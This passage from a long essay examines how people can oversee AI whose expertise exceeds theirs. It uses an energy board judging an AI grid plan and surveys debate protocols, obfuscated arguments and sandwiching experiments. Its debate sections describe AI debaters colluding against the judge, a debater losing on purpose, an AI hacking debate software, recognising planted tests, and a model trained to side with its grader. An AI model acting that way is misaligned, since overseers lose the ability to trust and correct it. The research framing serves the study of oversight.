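- other experts' appraisals of the rivals, including formal credentials;
- the rivals' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Goldman was writing about human experts. In the board's case, one of the rivals knows more about the grid than the other, and everyone in the room knows it.

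That weakens the evidence from arguments. Much of what experts say is *esoteric*, Goldman's word for statements whose truth a novice cannot assess. The novice can still notice if one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, in which case the first probably knows more. Goldman also allowed that quick, smooth answers might be a sign of mastery, though a poor one, because well-coached witnesses give them too. But language models answer quickly and smoothly whether they are right or wrong. If the AI rebuts everything the engineer says, the board learns that the AI knows more than she does, which nobody disputed, but still doesn't know which of them is right about the batteries.

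Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treated a degree as a form of agreement, in which established experts certify that a trainee has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. This works when the examiners know at least as much as the candidate. People cannot certify an AI's answers to questions that are too hard for them, even if they can certify that it answers their own hardest questions correctly.

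Evidence about interests remains more useful, because the board can use it without understanding the plan. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The board could ask who profits if it approves the plan, and whether the AI's training rewarded it for being right or for winning approval. Goldman thought that biases are hardest for a novice to detect when a whole field shares them. If every developer trains on human approval, buying a second AI from another company will not remove that bias.

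Goldman considered track records potentially the best evidence a novice can use to decide which experts to trust. A statement that only experts can assess at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. Hardly anyone in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore learn that astronomers have expertise without learning any astronomy, and could learn the same about an AI even if no person could follow its methods.

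Track records are weaker evidence about rare disasters, since an expert could produce a long run of sound plans and still fail dangerously often. They also show only that an expert can get answers right, and the board needs to know that the AI will tell the board what it knows. But the board can use Goldman's idea to settle this dispute. It could install the new pricing rule for 200 batteries in one town and have the AI and the engineer each write down how fast they expect the batteries to respond. A recorder would then graph the actual response in a form any member could read. The trial would cost very little compared with a blackout, but the board would run it only because an engineer had raised the alarm, and it would have no disagreement to investigate if every expert approved the plan.

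### Eight fields and twenty-eight pairs

Suppose eight specialists each approve their own part of the plan, and all eight reports are true. The board sees eight approvals and concludes that experts have checked the plan.

The experts have checked only a small part of the plan. Its eight fields form 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2), and the ministry has made nobody responsible for any of them. The fatal pair of steps joins two different fields, as do about seven in eight of the plan's pairs of steps (1,750,000 of 1,999,000) if each field has 250 steps.

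The ministry could appoint 28 joint teams, one for each pair of fields. Each team would examine 62,500 pairs of steps, which would take about six months at a minute per pair. The ministry could afford this for a national grid, but finding a flaw that requires knowledge of three fields would take 56 teams.

People sometimes rely on knowledge that no single person has. Over decades, a great many mathematicians divided up the work of classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of the theory of symmetry. The proof covers tens of thousands of pages, and according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's AI and mathematics column, no human had fully understood it. In November 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that its AI had translated the whole proof into a form that a computer can check. The translation revealed 96 errors in 47 published papers, but all were minor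 and correctable, and the theorem was still right.

Dividing the work succeeded there because mathematicians can state exactly what each part contributes to the others. Someone who uses another person's theorem has to know what it asserts and under what conditions, but can leave the proof to its author. So we can reasonably say that a group understands something no single member does if each part has a member who understands it, and the members know what every part requires from the rest. They can then answer a question about the whole by passing partial answers to each other.

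The eight specialists meet only the first condition. Together they know every fact needed to predict the blackout, but nobody has combined the facts. Yuen describes something similar in his own subject, where the techniques he had been missing were probably known "in some collective fashion" to people in neighbouring fields. Those techniques did not help him until the AI combined them with his own work.

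Experts could meet the second condition by stating what their approval depends on. The protection engineer might write that the relay setting is safe provided that the frequency changes this fast only when there is a fault. Someone at the ministry could then look for the person who guarantees this and find that nobody does, so the board would at least know about the gap. But the engineer can list only the assumptions she knows she is making. She may have worked for thirty years on grids where only faults changed the frequency so quickly, and never have thought of this as an assumption.

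### Experts who consult the same AI

A board could also ask several experts the same question and count the answers. Goldman showed with a little probability theory when this is a mistake. Let *H* be the claim that the plan is safe. If expert *X* believes it, the odds that the plan is safe rise by a factor of

P(*X* believes *H* | *H* is true) ÷ P(*X* believes *H* | *H* is false).

If a second expert, *Y*, agrees, the odds rise further by a factor of

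P(*Y* agrees | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is true) ÷ P(*Y* agrees | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is false).

Suppose *Y* repeats whatever *X* thinks, like the disciple of a guru. *Y* is then as likely to agree when *X* is wrong as when *X* is right, so the second factor is 1 and *Y*'s agreement adds no evidence that *X* is right.

Suppose a board asks eight engineers to review a plan, and each would approve a safe plan 90 per cent of the time and a flawed one 30 per cent of the time. One approval triples the odds that the plan is safe, so if the board began with even odds, it should be 75 per cent confident after one approval. If the engineers judged the plan independently, eight approvals multiply the odds by 3⁸, or 6,561, and the board can be more than 99.9 per cent confident. But if all eight asked the same AI and repeated its answer, and that answer is as reliable as one engineer's, the board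 should still be only 75 per cent confident, even though the eight approvals look the same as independent ones.

The philosopher David Coady disputes the general principle in *When experts disagree*, arguing that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that his examples are unconvincing. Experts who defer to an AI deserve some weight at least when they chose it after testing it against rivals, because their choice is evidence that the AI is reliable. But that choice is evidence about the AI in general, and the board would be wrong to count it eight times as evidence about this plan.

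Goldman allowed experts to learn from one another. *Y*'s agreement with *X* is still some evidence if *Y* listened to *X*'s reasons, looked for objections that *X* had missed and found answers to them. An engineer therefore adds evidence if she reads the AI's analysis and then uses her own calculations to look for errors in it. But if she asks the AI to summarise her 250 steps, she may end up relying on its simplified hourly model of the grid, and so may the other seven engineers.

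AI researchers, who know these systems better than almost anyone, say they already depend on them in this way. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he and his colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world" and that he will "barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who writes as roon, says that people there have "really no choice" but to have another copy of Astra, the company's model, read what the first copy produced. As roon recalls, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are two people's impressions, but they fit what companies report. Anthropic said that by August 2026 Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development work, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result.

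Depending on AI can also erode the expertise people need to check it. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the library less well and became worse at reading and debugging code. A comprehension audit that bans AI from the meeting would expose some of this loss, but it would not show whether an expert who answers every question fluently had learned the answers from the AI beforehand.

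Mathematicians have begun to disclose help from AI. *A Hardy space approximation supporting zero-free half-planes for the ζ-function* (2026) states that Claude checked the proofs for errors and searched the literature, and that the mathematicians verified all the results themselves. An energy board could require the same disclosure from its experts. It could also pay one team to examine the plan from the grid's records without using any AI. This would be slow and expensive, but that team's agreement would count for more than approval from several experts who had all used the same system.

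### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

In August 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids grocers make with oranges. The proof had 250 pages of mathematical argument and more than 3 gigabytes of computer code and data, according to the mathematics magazine Plus. The *Annals of Mathematics* recruited twelve referees to try to verify all of it, and held a conference to start them off.

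The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture gave up after four years. They had checked many parts carefully without finding an error, but according to Cambridge University Press' *Proving the Kepler Conjecture*, they lacked the time and energy to verify everything. The chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that he was 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but that the panel could not certify it. "We failed," said Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal. Hales's retrospective, *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), reports that the full proof appeared nearly eight years after he submitted it, when the editors also issued a policy admitting that they might not check the computer part of such proofs line by line.

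The editors published the proof knowing that it had not been fully checked, and several things had helped to make this gap clear. The journal had asked the referees to verify the proof completely, so any unchecked calculation counted as unfinished work, however convincing the rest was. The referees had the whole proof in pages and files, so they also knew what they had left unchecked. They had no deadline for accepting or rejecting it, and they had reason to be careful because Hales had published counterexamples to an earlier claimed proof.

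A ministry could reproduce some of these conditions by asking experts to list what they did and did not check, and by accepting "99 per cent certain, but unable to certify" as an answer. It usually asks whether they see a problem, and an expert who has looked at very little can truthfully say no. It would also have to give them time, which is harder when a minister has promised cheaper power by the winter.

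The ministry cannot give its experts a complete list of what to check. Any error in Hales's proof had to be somewhere in the 250 pages and the 3 gigabytes, but the effects of a grid plan depend on millions of devices and people that the plan may never mention. The experts could therefore read every page, report nothing unchecked, and still miss some of those effects.

### Unpacking the quasi-Riemann proof

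On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 groups of mathematical problems. They are hard to read. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) notes that some run to 170 or 200 pages, with so many parameters and nested limits that a reader may have to trace dependencies across many sections to find the central idea. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026), a more hostile assessment, calls most of them unreadable.

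The most celebrated is a 199-page proof of a quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the zeta function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the full Riemann hypothesis, all the important zeros lie on a single line, where their real part is 1/2. The October proof shows that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

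Within two weeks, number theorists could say what kind of proof it was. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that it introduced no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would need them. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". In Xie's outline, the proof starts from a sum that carries information about the primes and transforms it until older objects called cubic Gauss sums appear. A known symmetry of these sums then converts the problem into one for which mathematicians already had a good estimate. Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had developed some of the techniques for a different problem.

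On 23 October, Dunn told Georgia Tech for *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* that he and others were still trying to find out what makes the model's arguments work and how far the method can go. In November another mathematician thought of a simpler route, had GPT-6.1 Sol write a first proof and then improved it. The resulting paper, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026), is much shorter and easier to read, but it proves much less, excluding only zeros with a real part above 599/600.

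New results that build on a proof do not by themselves show that people understand it. *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026) describes how Cureton and Thorner extended the theorem to a wider family of functions, using an AI called AxiomProver to generate and verify the argument. Another paper, *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026), relies on the October theorem but says that nobody examined its proof or its computer-checked version for the paper. It states the theorem as an assumption, so readers can see exactly which results would fail if the theorem were false. The protection engineer's "provided that" would likewise let readers see what in the grid plan depends on an assumption.

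Number theorists could close their gap in understanding because the proof used concepts they already had. Understanding the grid plan's flaw requires no new concepts either. But the number theorists also knew what the proof was meant to show. Leech and colleagues note that the computer-checked version states the theorem in nine lines, using a standard definition of the zeta function, so readers could search the 199 pages for the step that led to it. The grid plan does not mention its important effect, and the experts have no reason to search for it.

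Experts can also study a proof without the model's private reasoning. A reader can judge any of the October proofs from the finished argument, though only ten came with even a compressed summary of what the model had tried. But experts judging a plan need to know which alternatives the AI rejected and which risks it considered too small to mention.

The quasi-Riemann proof also received far more attention than most AI work will. Of the 372 groups of problems, Xie's survey covered 38 that were chosen for their prominence, and it began with an AI reading of each one. When an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry in May 2026, nine mathematicians wrote a companion paper to verify the argument and explain it in terms people can understand. Park worries that fewer people will soon be able to do this, because American universities are training fewer mathematicians. Harvard has cut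 its intake of doctoral students by more than half, and George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026.

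## How debate between AIs is meant to expose what a judge misses

None of the eight specialists had a reason to read the pricing rule and the relay setting together. A second AI would have a reason if it knew as much as the first and were rewarded for exposing flaws in the plan. It could point the board to those two steps, and the board would then have to settle one dispute instead of judging the whole plan. In a *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, who decides which was more truthful and useful. Researchers study debate as a form of *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors at the task.

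### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with these steps:

1. Both AIs see a question, such as "Should the board approve this plan?"
2. Each AI states its answer.
3. The AIs take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
5. One AI wins and the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

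Nobody assigns the sides. An AI never has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, and both may give the same one.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the grid plan. Alice recommends approval because the plan will make power cheaper. Bob objects that the pricing rule and the relay setting will together cause a blackout. Alice replies that the batteries will not all respond at once. Bob shows the board the manufacturers' manuals, which give a response time of less than a second. The board can read the manuals without having to look at the plan's other 1,998 steps.

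A debate like this follows one line of argument out of a vast number of possible ones. Irving and colleagues compare it to the board game Go. Nobody can examine every possible game that follows an opening move, but one game between two very strong players is good evidence about whether the move was sound.

Debate was designed mainly for training. An AI debates a copy of itself many times, people judge the results, and the AI learns to give answers that it can defend. Afterwards it can answer without a debate. An energy board that heard a live debate would have weaker evidence. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told the interviewer Daniel Filan that a transcript supports the winner's answer only if the loser was really raising the relevant criticisms. She also pointed out that debate can only bring out what the AIs know.

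### Why lying should be the harder task

The method depends on the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to expose only one. If lying is harder, both AIs do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this as something experiments must test in each setting.

To show what debate could achieve in principle, they replaced the human judge with a computer program, *H*, that runs in *polynomial time*. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. Roughly speaking, such programs finish in a reasonable time. The questions *H* can settle depend on what it hears:

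| What the judge hears | When the answer to question *q* is yes | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | *H*(*q*) accepts | P |
| One AI's argument, *x* | Some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) accept | NP |
| An argument *x* and a reply *y* | Some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accept for every *y* | One level above NP |
| Many turns, in a number that grows polynomially with the question | Some *x*₀, for every *x*₁, for some *x*₂, and so on, makes *H* accept | PSPACE |

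A large sudoku puzzle is a typical problem in NP. It may take a very long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a completed one. PSPACE contains every question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. It includes everything in NP and, computer scientists believe, much more. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves. A novice could not work that out, but could watch two perfect players and count the score at the end.

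The theorem is that for any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge before whom perfect play leads to the right answer. A judge who hears only one AI can settle only questions in NP. The second AI is needed for the condition "for every *y*" in the table, which requires Alice's argument to survive every possible reply. The judge cannot try them all, but if Bob plays perfectly and finds no refutation, none exists.

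The theorem therefore needs a Bob who never misses a refutation, which in general takes unlimited computing power. It also needs a judge who applies the rule without error, and facts that the debaters cannot fake. As Irving and colleagues note, two people cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. In practice the debaters must also be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Using one model for both sides makes them equally strong. Training must also find good play, and it could get stuck in a cycle where both AIs become honest, forget how to catch a liar, and one of them starts lying again. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to answer every question in PSPACE.

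### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

Debaters can expose a false claim about a huge calculation in a few rounds, as Irving and colleagues illustrate with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. Her two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one is false. Bob points to a false one, Alice splits that half and gives a count for each part, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and whether that last number is prime.

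The same method works for a simulation. Suppose it models the grid one second at a time, and Alice and Bob disagree about the grid's state after an hour. Alice describes the grid halfway through, and Bob chooses the half-hour that contains the error. They keep halving the interval, and after 12 rounds they have narrowed the dispute to one second, which could be the second in which the relays open.

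This fails when events are random. If each battery responds after a random delay, Alice could choose delays that each look plausible to the judge but together keep the batteries from ever responding at the same time.

When the method does work, the judge has very little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a version in which Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation and Bob names one faulty step. For a calculation of about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits (ones or zeros). Twenty identify the step Bob named, and the other three give its two inputs and its result. Their proof also assumes that Bob can find any error that exists.

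### Questioning a saved copy

OpenAI researchers tested debate with people in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Two people who understood the question argued before a judge who did not, and one of them had to defend a wrong answer. The researchers wanted judges to identify the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, within ten minutes.

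In free discussion, dishonest debaters often avoided exposure by ignoring awkward questions, pretending not to understand them or changing the subject. Even very able judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the truth. The researchers then made debaters set out their arguments as a few short claims, object to particular claims and argue about one objection at a time. Dishonest debaters responded by making vague claims and later giving them whatever meaning was convenient.

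Alice could do this with the word "disturbance". She might claim that engineers have tested the new relay setting against every severe disturbance. If Bob asks for the test with the batteries, she replies that a price change is not a disturbance. If he then says that nobody has tested the batteries, she replies that the tests covered every kind of disturbance.

*Cross-examination* makes this much harder. Bob puts his question to a saved copy of Alice from the moment she made the claim. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it cannot tell which meaning will help her. If its answer contradicts what Alice argues later, Bob can quote it to the judge. A dishonest Alice therefore has to either settle every detail of her story in advance, which gives Bob a fixed story to attack, or risk contradicting herself. People can't be copied, so the researchers approximated this with teams of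 two.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP. NEXP contains questions whose answers have proofs that may be far too long for anyone to read, though a judge could check any small part. This result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem that none of these rules had solved. A dishonest debater could often win with an *obfuscated argument*, which has many steps and a fatal flaw that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can locate. As far as they could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

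The debater starts from an answer that may be wrong and picks a supporting claim that an honest debater might make. The claim should be true if the answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong. Without finding out whether the claim is true, the debater defends it with another chosen the same way, and keeps repeating this step. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many plausible false claims that support the answer.

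An honest debater may be sure that an answer is wrong and still not know where the argument for it fails. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Quick tests can show whether a large number has factors without finding any. Finding them can take vastly longer, which is why RSA encryption is hard to break. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some value *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to find the factors to know which.

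Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because the two sides' arguments look so different. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. An expert often knows an answer through concepts and experience that a layperson lacks. To convince a lay judge, the expert has to replace that knowledge with a long chain of simple steps, and may not be able to use it to tell which step in an opponent's chain is false. Honest arguments were also long. Two examples reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim to decide correctly.

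Checking steps at random is useful only when there are many errors to find. If just one of the grid plan's 2,000 steps contains a fatal flaw and the board checks 50 of them, it has a 2.5 per cent chance of finding the flaw. For a 95 per cent chance, it would have to check 1,900. Suppose the board initially thought the plan was as likely to be flawed as not. After 50 checks that found nothing wrong, it should still put the chance of a flaw at 49.4 per cent, though its members would probably feel much safer than that.

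An obfuscated argument can leave the board with an unrecognised gap because, under the debate's rules, the judge assumes there is no flaw if Bob cannot exhibit one. Bob may have learned from hundreds of similar plans that this one will probably fail, yet be unable to name the two steps responsible. The board would hear a detailed case for the plan and a vague warning against it, and every step it checked would be correct. The board could instead reject any long argument that Bob insists contains a hidden flaw, but then a dishonest Bob could block every good plan by making the same claim.

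Barnes and Christiano concluded that the earlier theorems had been too optimistic. If the debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use randomness, so in theory debate is little better than listening to one AI.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its simplest protocol, one AI, Alice, writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Another AI, Bob, points to one step he thinks is wrong, and a person judges that step. Alice cannot hide a flaw from Bob, because he can predict how a person would judge every step.

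If the task takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs only slightly more computation, proportional to *T* log *T*, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is, so a person could check a contract of any length by judging a fixed number of sentences. The protocol also prevents Alice from choosing convenient random delays for the batteries, because she and Bob generate the random numbers together.

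*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later account of this work, uses the career of Robert Moses to show why such checks matter. Moses never held elected office in New York, but he drafted state laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed these laws did not know how much power they were giving him. An equally skilled lawyer with a reason to oppose Moses could have shown them.

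This protocol would catch the grid plan's flaw if Alice wrote out a check of all 1,999,000 pairs of steps, which an AI could probably do. Other arguments may be too long for even an AI to write out. A model may answer a question with a rule of thumb learned from an enormous amount of data, and a version of its argument that a person could check might be as long as the data. If every thousand steps of Alice's reasoning became a billion steps small enough for a person to check, she could not write them down.

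Alice could write a short version and expand only the part that Bob disputes, but then obfuscated arguments become possible again. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a remedy in which Bob tests whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. For the claim about factors, Bob could multiply two primes himself and ask a fresh copy of Alice where the factors of the result lie. Since he would already know the answer, he could expose a false one. But for some problems nobody knows how to make up a realistic question together with its answer, and Alice might also reply that she doesn't know.

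### Putting probabilities on claims

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, presented a protocol, developed with Piliouras, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks her argument down into a few smaller claims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each claim is to be true.
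4. Alice picks one claim and states whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that claim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

In the last round, Alice receives

*s* · (*v* − *p*),

where *p* is Bob's probability for the final claim and *v* is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not. The direction *s* is +1 if Alice called the estimate too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The earlier rounds use a similar formula to check whether Bob's estimates for the smaller claims fit his estimate for the larger one.

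Suppose Alice supports a false answer with four claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. Bob gives each claim a 75 per cent chance of being true, and adds that one of them is certainly false. If Alice picks one and calls his estimate too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the rest of the time, which averages zero. She does no better by calling it too high, so hiding the flaw gains her nothing on average, even though Bob cannot find it.

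*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the main theorem, which has two halves. In this version, three new co-authors corrected an error in the original. Let *d* be the depth of the debate, which sets the number of rounds, and let *ρ* measure how fragile the argument is.

- *Completeness*: if Alice knows the right answers to all the claims and her argument is stable enough, she can earn at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
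- *Soundness*: whatever Alice does, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average to P(Alice is right)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*, where *η* is an error that Bob can make smaller by computing more.

An Alice who is right about 60 per cent of questions can thus earn little more than 60 per cent of what an always honest Alice can count on, so training should favour honesty. Bob's work grows by a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims per round. That factor is 4,096 for four claims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her argument into a few claims at a time.

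### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

An argument is *ρ-stable* if small doubts about its parts cause only limited doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each supporting claim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most *ρ* · *ε*.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. If 200 of 300 studies favour the drug, 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong for it to lose its majority. Suppose 50 of the 200, chosen at random, were wrong. Each of the 200 would have a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, and the conclusion would certainly fail. The conclusion's risk is four times that of each study, so *ρ* is 4.

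The grid plan's safety may depend on every one of its 2,000 steps. If one randomly chosen step were wrong, each step would have a 0.05 per cent chance of being the wrong one, but the plan would certainly fail. This makes *ρ* 2,000. Alice could split the plan in half, then split one of the halves, and so on for 11 rounds, but the risk can double in each round, growing by a factor of up to 2,048. The guaranteed reward for honesty would be so small that training would need thousands of debates to detect it, so debate would lose its advantage over checking every step.

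If an argument is not stable, the protocol rejects it even when its conclusion is true. Overseers will therefore reject some good plans, but this is much better than approving a plan with a hidden flaw. Alice can sometimes avoid rejection by finding a more stable argument. A programmer whose code is too complicated to inspect can supply many tests, so that the case for the code still holds if a few of them are poor. Similarly, Alice could use a regional trial, a laboratory test and simulations by separate teams to support the claim that the relays will stay closed. This would help only if the pieces of evidence were independent of each other, which a judge may find hard to tell.

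In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it solved the problem in the examples where she had found it. She said the difficulty had always been to distinguish honest long, fragile arguments from dishonest ones, and this protocol rejects both. She would prefer one that could recognise when the debaters know which part of an argument to distrust. Irving agreed that researchers need more experiments with people, and explained that the protocol requires Bob to know what Alice knows, for instance because they are the same model and he can read her internal activity.

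Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether anyone can count on having two equally able AIs, one of which is truthful. They show that a judge can manage with a single, untrusted AI if the conclusion would stay the same when a small fraction *ε* of the human judgements behind it were wrong. The judge then needs to check a number of judgements proportional to 1/*ε*. They also cite a proof that some calculations have no such shortcut. If the result depends on every judgement, the judge may have to check them all. With either one AI or two, the known shortcuts work best for arguments that can survive a few mistakes, so they are less well suited to a plan that a single bad pair of steps can ruin.

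### What the debaters have to learn

These theorems assume that an AI's advantage over people is mainly in computation. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think it is more likely to come from knowing facts about the world that people have not learned. They doubt that any physical machine will efficiently solve the hardest cases of problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. In their view, a program like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeds because it has learned what kinds of cases nature produces.

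Debate is poorly suited to knowledge that comes from patterns in large amounts of data. Barnes gave Filan the example of an AI that defends a rule of thumb by saying it worked on all its training data. The judge could not check this without going through the data. If Alice expects battery owners to behave in a certain way because of patterns in millions of records, she may have no chain of small steps for the judge to check.

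Lechner and colleagues also point out that debaters have to learn from past verdicts how a judge will decide, and that they never see the true answers. In one case the researchers constructed, debaters who each try to win can be wrong in half of all rounds, however long they continue, whereas debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. In ordinary learning of this kind, a few wrong labels lead to roughly as many extra mistakes, but in debate, a few wrong verdicts from the judge can lead to several times as many, and the multiple grows with the difficulty of what the debaters have to learn. These are worst cases, so they do not show how often training would go wrong, but they suggest that a judge who is nearly always right may not produce an AI that is nearly always right.

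### Debaters who cooperate against the judge

Lechner and colleagues' cooperating debaters both aim to learn the truth. Alice and Bob might instead share an aim that the judge would reject, especially if they are copies of one model. If both aimed to get the board to approve the grid plan, Bob could attack its budget vigorously and never mention the relays. The board would see a lively debate and believe that a capable opponent had raised the strongest objections it could find.

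Irving and colleagues reply that the game is *zero-sum*, meaning one debater's gain is always the other's loss. If Alice hides a flaw and Bob says nothing, he gives up a debate he could have won. Taking turns letting each other win would not help them either, because their gains and losses still cancel out over any series of debates. Irving and colleagues also advise against rewarding both AIs for appearing honest, because both could then win by telling the same lie.

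This is a good reply if the debaters only want to win. The experiments on o3, in which further training made the model side more and more with its grader, suggest that training can push a model in that direction. But the rules determine only how the debate is scored, not what the AIs want. If both also care whether the board approves the plan, Bob may lose on purpose. Irving and colleagues discuss a related danger, in which Alice breaks into the software that runs the debate and arranges for both sides to win forever. Bob could win by reporting her, but Irving and colleagues admit they are somewhat uneasy about relying on him to do so. A ministry could plant a flaw in the plan to see whether Bob reports it, though a capable Bob might recognise the test.

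### The claim at the end of the debate

A person has to judge the last claim however well Alice and Bob debate, and the theorems take the quality of that judgement as given. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to whether one statement follows from three others, all full of unfamiliar words. The judge may be able to tell from the form of the sentences alone that it does. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this unsettling, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

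The energy board could face the same difficulty. Suppose Bob reduces his case to a simple argument: the relays open when the frequency changes faster than 1 hertz per second, and the batteries will change it at 1.2 hertz per second, so the relays will open. The board can follow this without knowing what a hertz is. But Alice replies that the relays respond to the average over half a second, while Bob's figure is a peak that lasts a tenth of a second. She may be right or may have made this up. The board now has to judge a claim about averaging periods, which it understands less well than Bob's original claim.

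The debaters can work down to something simpler only if the concepts involved break down into simpler ones, and Irving and colleagues point out that much human reasoning uses concepts nobody has managed to formalise. A good argument might also depend on a way of weighing evidence that is new to the judge. A debater would first have to convince the judge that this method is sound, which may be impossible. People also tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a board that has always thought of relays as protection may side with Alice for that reason alone.

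Irving and colleagues would let a debate end in an admission of ignorance, and want judges to reward an AI that can show a question is too hard to settle in the time available. The board would then know there was something it did not understand. If it chose whichever claim about averaging periods sounded more familiar, it would be guessing, and its members might well believe they had understood.

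## What experiments with debate and AI critics have found

To measure how often judges are wrong, researchers pick questions with known answers, have people or AI models judge debates about them, and compare the verdicts with those answers. Many also ask the judges how confident they are, which shows whether those who were wrong recognised the gap in their understanding.

Most of these experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI or person argues for one answer and the judge questions them. Researchers usually assign consultants the wrong answer in about half of the sessions, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right only about half the time.

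### Ways to imitate an understanding gap

An experiment needs a judge who understands less than the debaters, and someone who can tell whether the judge was right. *Sandwiching*, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, provides both. As Carro, Mester and colleagues explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), it involves a non-expert, an AI that can do the task but might not do it as people intend, and an expert whose answers set the standard. The non-expert tries to do the task reliably with the AI's help and to have good reason to trust the result. For example, volunteers with no engineering training could judge an AI's plan for a small town's grid, and engineers who had already studied the plan could grade their verdicts.

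Researchers create the gap in several ways, which imitate different difficulties:

| Method | What the judge lacks | Where it differs from the energy board's position |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a text that the debaters can read | Facts, and the chance to read something long | The judge already has all the concepts |
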